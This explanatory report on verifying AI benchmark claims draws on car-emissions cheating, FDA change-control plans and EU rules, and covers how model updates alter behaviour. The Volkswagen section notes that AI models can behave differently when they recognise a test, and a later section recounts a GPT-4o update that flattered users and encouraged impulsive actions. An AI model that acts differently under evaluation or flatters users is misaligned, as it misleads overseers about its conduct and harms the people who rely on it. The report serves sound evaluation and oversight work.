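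The rollers have to reproduce air resistance and tyre friction, so engineers measure these on a track. They bring the car up to speed, put it in neutral and time how quickly it slows down. An error at this stage affects every later laboratory result. After complaints from drivers, the EPA audited Hyundai and Kia and found that their resistance figures were too low. In November 2012 the companies reduced the fuel-economy ratings of about 900,000 cars, most of them by one or two miles per gallon, and offered to compensate owners for the extra fuel. They agreed to a $100 million civil penalty in 2014. The government alleged that they had picked favourable results from many tests instead of using the average.

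AI developers do something similar when they publish the best result from several settings. The Hyundai case also shows that a spot check has to cover the inputs to a test, because a regulator that repeated the laboratory drive with Hyundai's own resistance figures would have reproduced Hyundai's error. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's coding scores with OpenAI's own harness, which confirms that the scores are real but not that the harness gives a fair comparison. An AI spot check should also rerun the test in a common harness and average a fresh set of runs.

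Checking a minority of results can be enough to deter companies from inflating many of them. If a regulator checks a random 15% of results, a company that inflates one has a 15% chance of being caught, but a company that inflates ten has an 80% chance. A fine would have to be nearly seven times the gain to make inflating a single result unprofitable on average. Navaie proposes random audits of research, with a lottery to decide which major safety claims an outside team must try to reproduce, so that a laboratory can't avoid checks on its strongest claims by presenting them as less important.

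AI developers could pay into a common fund for independent reruns of their benchmark tests. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $360,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI but more than most university groups can afford. Car makers pay the EPA fees that help fund its testing, and they owe those fees whatever the results. Payments into the AI fund could work the same way.

Navaie also points out that a developer that pays for hostile checks of its claims is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, because the checks take time and money. Conferences, research funders and regulators could remove this disadvantage by making checks a condition for everyone, as the medical journals did in 2005.

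AI has no equivalent of the EPA's procedure yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Its voluntary AI Technology Evaluation programme comes closest to a public test. Developers submit models, NIST runs them on data that developers may not use for training, and participants see how their models compare with competing systems, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But Defense One (2026) reports that the first tasks cover only image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme can't yet check the claims in a typical launch post. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published guidance for outside testers in July,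 but it covers only existing automated tests.

The EPA's older fuel-economy test made cars look more economical than they were on the road, but it still let buyers compare them. When the agency added faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather for 2008 models, most ratings fell. No one agrees on how to measure intelligence or alignment, but a standard AI test could start with something narrow, such as how often a model at its default setting gets a hidden set of factual questions wrong.

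### When the product detects the test

The EPA's emissions tests also follow a fixed procedure, and Volkswagen exploited that. From the 2009 model year, software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a pollutant that harms the lungs.

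The cars passed for years, and repeating the EPA's test would never have exposed the problem because the cars would have responded the same way each time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens exceeded the limit many times over, while a BMW generally stayed within it, so the equipment was not the cause. After the researchers reported this in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but California's regulators tested them again and found that the excess emissions persisted. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. The EPA then told all manufacturers that it might add tests under unannounced driving conditions.

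AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, without anyone programming them to do so. Investigators eventually found the code that switched Volkswagen's emissions controls, but a habit that a model picked up in training is harder to trace because it isn't in a separate piece of software. Fear of punishment is also a weaker safeguard, because a model can learn to cheat without its engineers intending it.

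The remedy carries over better to AI. An assessor can compare how a model behaves in standard tests and in a random sample of real work, and the developer can publish both results. If a model broke its instructions in 0.1% of tests and 2% of real tasks, that gap would be a warning, though the assessor would have to check that the real tasks weren't simply harder. Assessors can also change the test conditions without notice, as the EPA said it would.

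Such checks raise the secrecy objection again, because real work contains customers' private data. Developers could begin with their own staff's tasks, as OpenAI did when it replayed 54,218 of them, and let an outside assessor choose which ones to replay. A replay is still a simulation, though, and the model might recognise it as one. The closest equivalent to the researchers' drive on ordinary roads is a record of what the model did during real work.

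## What is a past result worth after the model changes?

A record of real work takes months to build, and AI products rarely stay the same for that long. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT within a year of launching it in May 2024. Each involved new training, but the name stayed the same. A developer that cites old results for an updated product assumes the update changed nothing important.

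### What can change under one name

A company can change at least six parts of a product separately, and a snapshot holds only the first of them constant.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message | Anthropic told its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep its answers short |
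| Safeguards | A review layer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in a computer-use test from 22.0% to 4.3% |
| Routing between models or servers | A fallback model took over nine of Claude Fable 5.2's tasks on Agents' Last Exam |
| Serving software, which runs the model on the company's computers | A fault made some Claude models discard the most probable next word |
| Harness and default settings | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium |

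Programmers who build on a model can usually request either a dated snapshot or an alias, a general name that points to whichever snapshot the company currently recommends. When the company points the alias to a new snapshot, every application that uses the alias switches automatically. A test result for an alias therefore needs a date, because the same request may reach a different model a month later. People who use a chat app usually can't choose a snapshot.

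Snapshots also expire. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reported that OpenAI maintained them for only a few months in 2023. Willison (2023) asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that kept changing in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways". After a company withdraws a model, its published scores still apply to that model, but outsiders can't reproduce them or test the model on newer benchmarks. Saved answers preserve part of the evidence, because testers can regrade them if someone finds errors in the answer key.

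### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known study of a model changing while keeping the same name, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. At first they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

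All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When AI as Normal Technology tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no small factors, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that they were prime, and the June version almost always guessed that they were composite. Neither version was really testing for primes, and the June version had only switched to the opposite guess.

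Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is weaker evidence of lost ability than it looks, because the March score is easy to match by checking only each number's last digit. Since the March version got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. About 67% of the composites in the range they used end in an even digit or a 5, so someone who called those numbers composite and all the others prime would also score about 84%.

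The model's behaviour did change, however. The researchers had told the models to reason step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 did not do so, so its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. On a second test, which involved counting the numbers in a range that had a certain property, GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without the instruction to reason, the March version had scored only about 27%. The June version may still have been able to do the task if it had written out the steps, but a customer whose software relied on the old prompt got worse answers. GPT-3.5's score on the prime test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, so even the direction of a change in one model is a poor guide to another.

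### An update that passed its checks

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the release. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results from users.

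The trial with users was not an independent check, because OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also used such ratings, among other measures, to judge trials. A model that learns to please its raters will tend to do well on both. OpenAI also found that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination, so testing them separately could not have ruled it out.

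By Sunday, April 27, early use and feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

### The same weights on faulty servers

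In 2025, Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic had not changed the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults in its serving systems.

The first of three faults in Anthropic's system began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second fault, which began on August 25, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious errors in code. In the third, a shortcut for finding the most probable next words occasionally returned completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had hidden this flaw until Anthropic removed the workaround.

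Customers using the same snapshot could get different quality depending on where they bought it. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

Anthropic's benchmarks didn't detect these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose the misrouting lowered the success rate on a coding task from 80% to 60%. The average would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 3.2 points with 16% affected, as in the worst hour. If a tester runs 500 tasks before and after the change, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the test would often miss even the larger drop.

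Individual users had a better chance of noticing, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server. People began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints from the usual ones and did not investigate until late that month. Its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, also made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, but the fix did not reach every platform until September 18.

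### A confirmed regression in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that another set of complaints was justified. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the product around the models.

| Change | Dates | Effect | Why checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Tests had shown a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed |
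| Clearing of old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | March 26 to April 10 | A fault cleared it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its choices | The fault appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it |
| A system prompt that limited the length of answers | April 16 to 20 | Coding quality fell | The original set of tests showed no loss |

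The underlying models had not changed, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A February benchmark score for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore still be accurate for the model, but a Claude Code score from the same month no longer reflected the performance its users were getting.

Users again supplied the most important evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to research it first. Anthropic did not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely matched its findings. Many Anthropic staff had missed the problems because they were using different builds from the public's.

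Anthropic identified the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Detecting a drop that small takes a large test. If a model's score falls from 70% to 67%, a test that gives each version different tasks needs about 3,750 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If both versions take the same tasks and their results differ on only one task in ten, about 870 tasks are enough.

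### Ways to carry evidence over

Repeating every test on the new version is the safest approach, but it is slow. In the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the European Commission (2025) says at least 20 business days is suitable for most serious-risk tests. A developer could spend that long testing a new model every two months, but not every change to a system prompt.

A less demanding option is a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that a developer runs before releasing each change to check that nothing has got worse. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic said it would run a broad suite on each affected model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. After the 2025 faults, it also promised to run tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

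A regression suite detects only the kinds of failure its designers thought of. OpenAI's tests had nothing on sycophancy until after the GPT-4o update.

The FDA has a more formal system for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a change plan with its application to sell a device, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain:

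- a description of each specific change
- a protocol that sets out the data, tests and pass marks for each change in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together

The agency's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan lets the manufacturer make the system faster if its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves alone) stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the system, makes it 20% faster and shows that it is statistically equivalent to the old version, so it can release the update. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover doses. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the final version of the guidance,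 which also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application.

The pass mark has to specify the size of the test. If a system's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, a test with 100 cancers for each version would fail to show a significant difference about three times in four. A manufacturer could then call the versions equivalent only because its test was too small.

The FDA also limits gradual decline in device performance. Companies can get some new devices cleared by comparing them with an older device. If the older device has a change plan, they must use the version from before any changes made under that plan. If they could use the latest update instead, six successive updates that each lost one point of performance, a loss small enough to be tolerated, would leave patients with a device six points worse.

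An AI developer could write a similar plan for changes to prompts, safeguards and serving software. New training would be harder to cover because it can alter how a general-purpose model behaves on almost anything, while the FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, all within the device's intended use. A plan would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if it had included a pass mark for sycophancy.

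### "Similarly safe" models in the EU

The EU's code lets developers rely on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each type of serious risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
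- The developer knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

Under the second condition, a higher score on a test of dangerous ability counts against the model, whereas launch posts usually present higher scores as improvements. The provision therefore mostly helps smaller or cheaper models, since a developer's most capable new model will usually score higher than its predecessor.

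A developer that meets the conditions doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators, give them free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of the report. It still has to explain to the EU's AI Office why the comparison is valid.

The provision has three weaknesses. A model already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full risk assessment, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. It is unclear whether a model that skipped parts of the assessment as "similarly safe" could later become a reference, which would allow the gradual decline that the FDA's rule prevents. The benchmarks measure a model's abilities,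 so the code relies on the developer to know about differences in its tendencies. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's only evidence of such a difference was its testers' unease.

The code is stricter about deliberate changes to a model already on sale. If giving the model new training, new tools or more computing power when it runs materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. But it need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" (*Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's copy of the code), so someone has to judge how similar the two versions are.

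### How much should old results count?

Suppose the old version of an assistant failed 5 times in 10,000 trials, and the new version has not failed in 500 trials. Statisticians can combine the two records by giving each old trial a weight *w* between 0 and 1, a method called a power prior. With *w* = 0.1, the old record counts as 1,000 trials with half a failure.

Start with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any results come in. After the weighted results, the failure rate of the new version follows a beta distribution:

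Beta(1 + 5*w*, 501 + 9,995*w*)

The first number is one plus the weighted failures, and the second is one plus the successes, old and new. The true rate has a 95% chance of being below the 95% upper bound.

| Weight of old trials | Old record counts as | 95% upper bound on new failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 failures in 10,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 failures in 5,000 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 failures in 1,000 | 0.26% |
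| 0 | Nothing | 0.60% |

The last bound is also what the rule of three gives for 500 clean trials. Every row uses the same evidence, but the bound varies by a factor of six depending only on the judgement of similarity. The developer can advertise fewer than one failure in 500 uses (0.2%) only if the old trials count for at least about a fifth.

The 500 new trials are too few to settle the question. If the new version failed at the old rate of 0.05%, it would complete 500 trials without a failure about 78% of the time. If it failed five times as often, it would still do so about 29% of the time. The developer could avoid most of the argument by running another 2,500 trials. If none failed, the new version would have 3,000 clean trials of its own, giving an upper bound of 0.10% on its failure rate.

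When more trials are too expensive, the weight given to old results should depend on what changed. A repair to the serving software that leaves every answer the same would justify a weight close to 1. A new system prompt would justify less, and new training much less, especially if the failures are rare. The developer can also give both versions the same inputs and count how often their answers differ. Chen and colleagues found that 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June on their counting test. But two versions that agree on 99% of ordinary tasks can differ on the one task in 2,000 that the old version failed.

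The developer should decide how much weight to give old results before it sees the new ones. Otherwise it can choose the weight that supports the number it wants to advertise, as a drug company could once choose its main outcome after a trial. An outside assessor should also see the list of changes, since a developer has a commercial reason to call an update minor. Even an honest developer can get the weight wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic had no reason to discount its old results for Claude Sonnet 4 because it did not yet know about the faults in its servers.

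### When the benchmark changes too

Past scores can also stop being comparable with new ones when the test changes, as when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath and Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Scores from before and after such a revision don't belong on the same trend line.

If a developer releases a new model and switches to a new benchmark at the same time, readers can't tell how much each change affected the score. Suppose the old model scored 70% on the old benchmark and the new model scores 82% on the new one. If the old model scores 78% on the new benchmark, the new model is four points better on it, and the other eight points of the increase come from the easier test. Testing the old model on the new benchmark takes one extra run, as long as the old model is still available.

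When the old model is gone, testers may still be able to compare it with a new one on questions that appear in both versions of a benchmark. FrontierMath has 203 problems that Epoch AI did not change, so a tester with saved results for each problem could compare the models on those. If a correction changed only the answer key, the tester could also regrade the saved answers. Neither method works if the developer published only a total score.

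Exam boards face a similar problem when they change their questions each year. They can estimate the difference in difficulty from questions or candidates that two years' exams have in common. For AI, a tester would run several models on both benchmarks and use the results to convert other models' scores from one benchmark to the other.

Multiplying the odds of success by a fixed factor is a better way to convert scores from an old benchmark to a new one than subtracting a fixed number of points, because scores can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose one model scores 80% on the old benchmark and 60% on the new one. Its odds of solving a task fall from 4:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of 0.375. Another model that scored 90% on the old benchmark had odds of 9:1, so its predicted odds on the new one are about 3.4:1, or a score of 77%. Subtracting 20 points would have given 70%.

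Either conversion assumes that the new benchmark is harder by the same amount for every model. That assumption is wrong if some models had access to leaked answers. When Cursor blocked access to known fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 lost 14 points but Opus 4.6 lost less than one. A tester who had linked the two versions using only Opus 4.6 would have concluded that they were almost equally difficult. Testers should use several models, publish how much the results disagree, and mark where the benchmark changed on any chart that shows both series.

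Past results are easiest to link to new ones while the old models can still be run. Before withdrawing a snapshot, a developer could run it on the benchmarks that are replacing the old ones and give its answers to an outside assessor to keep.
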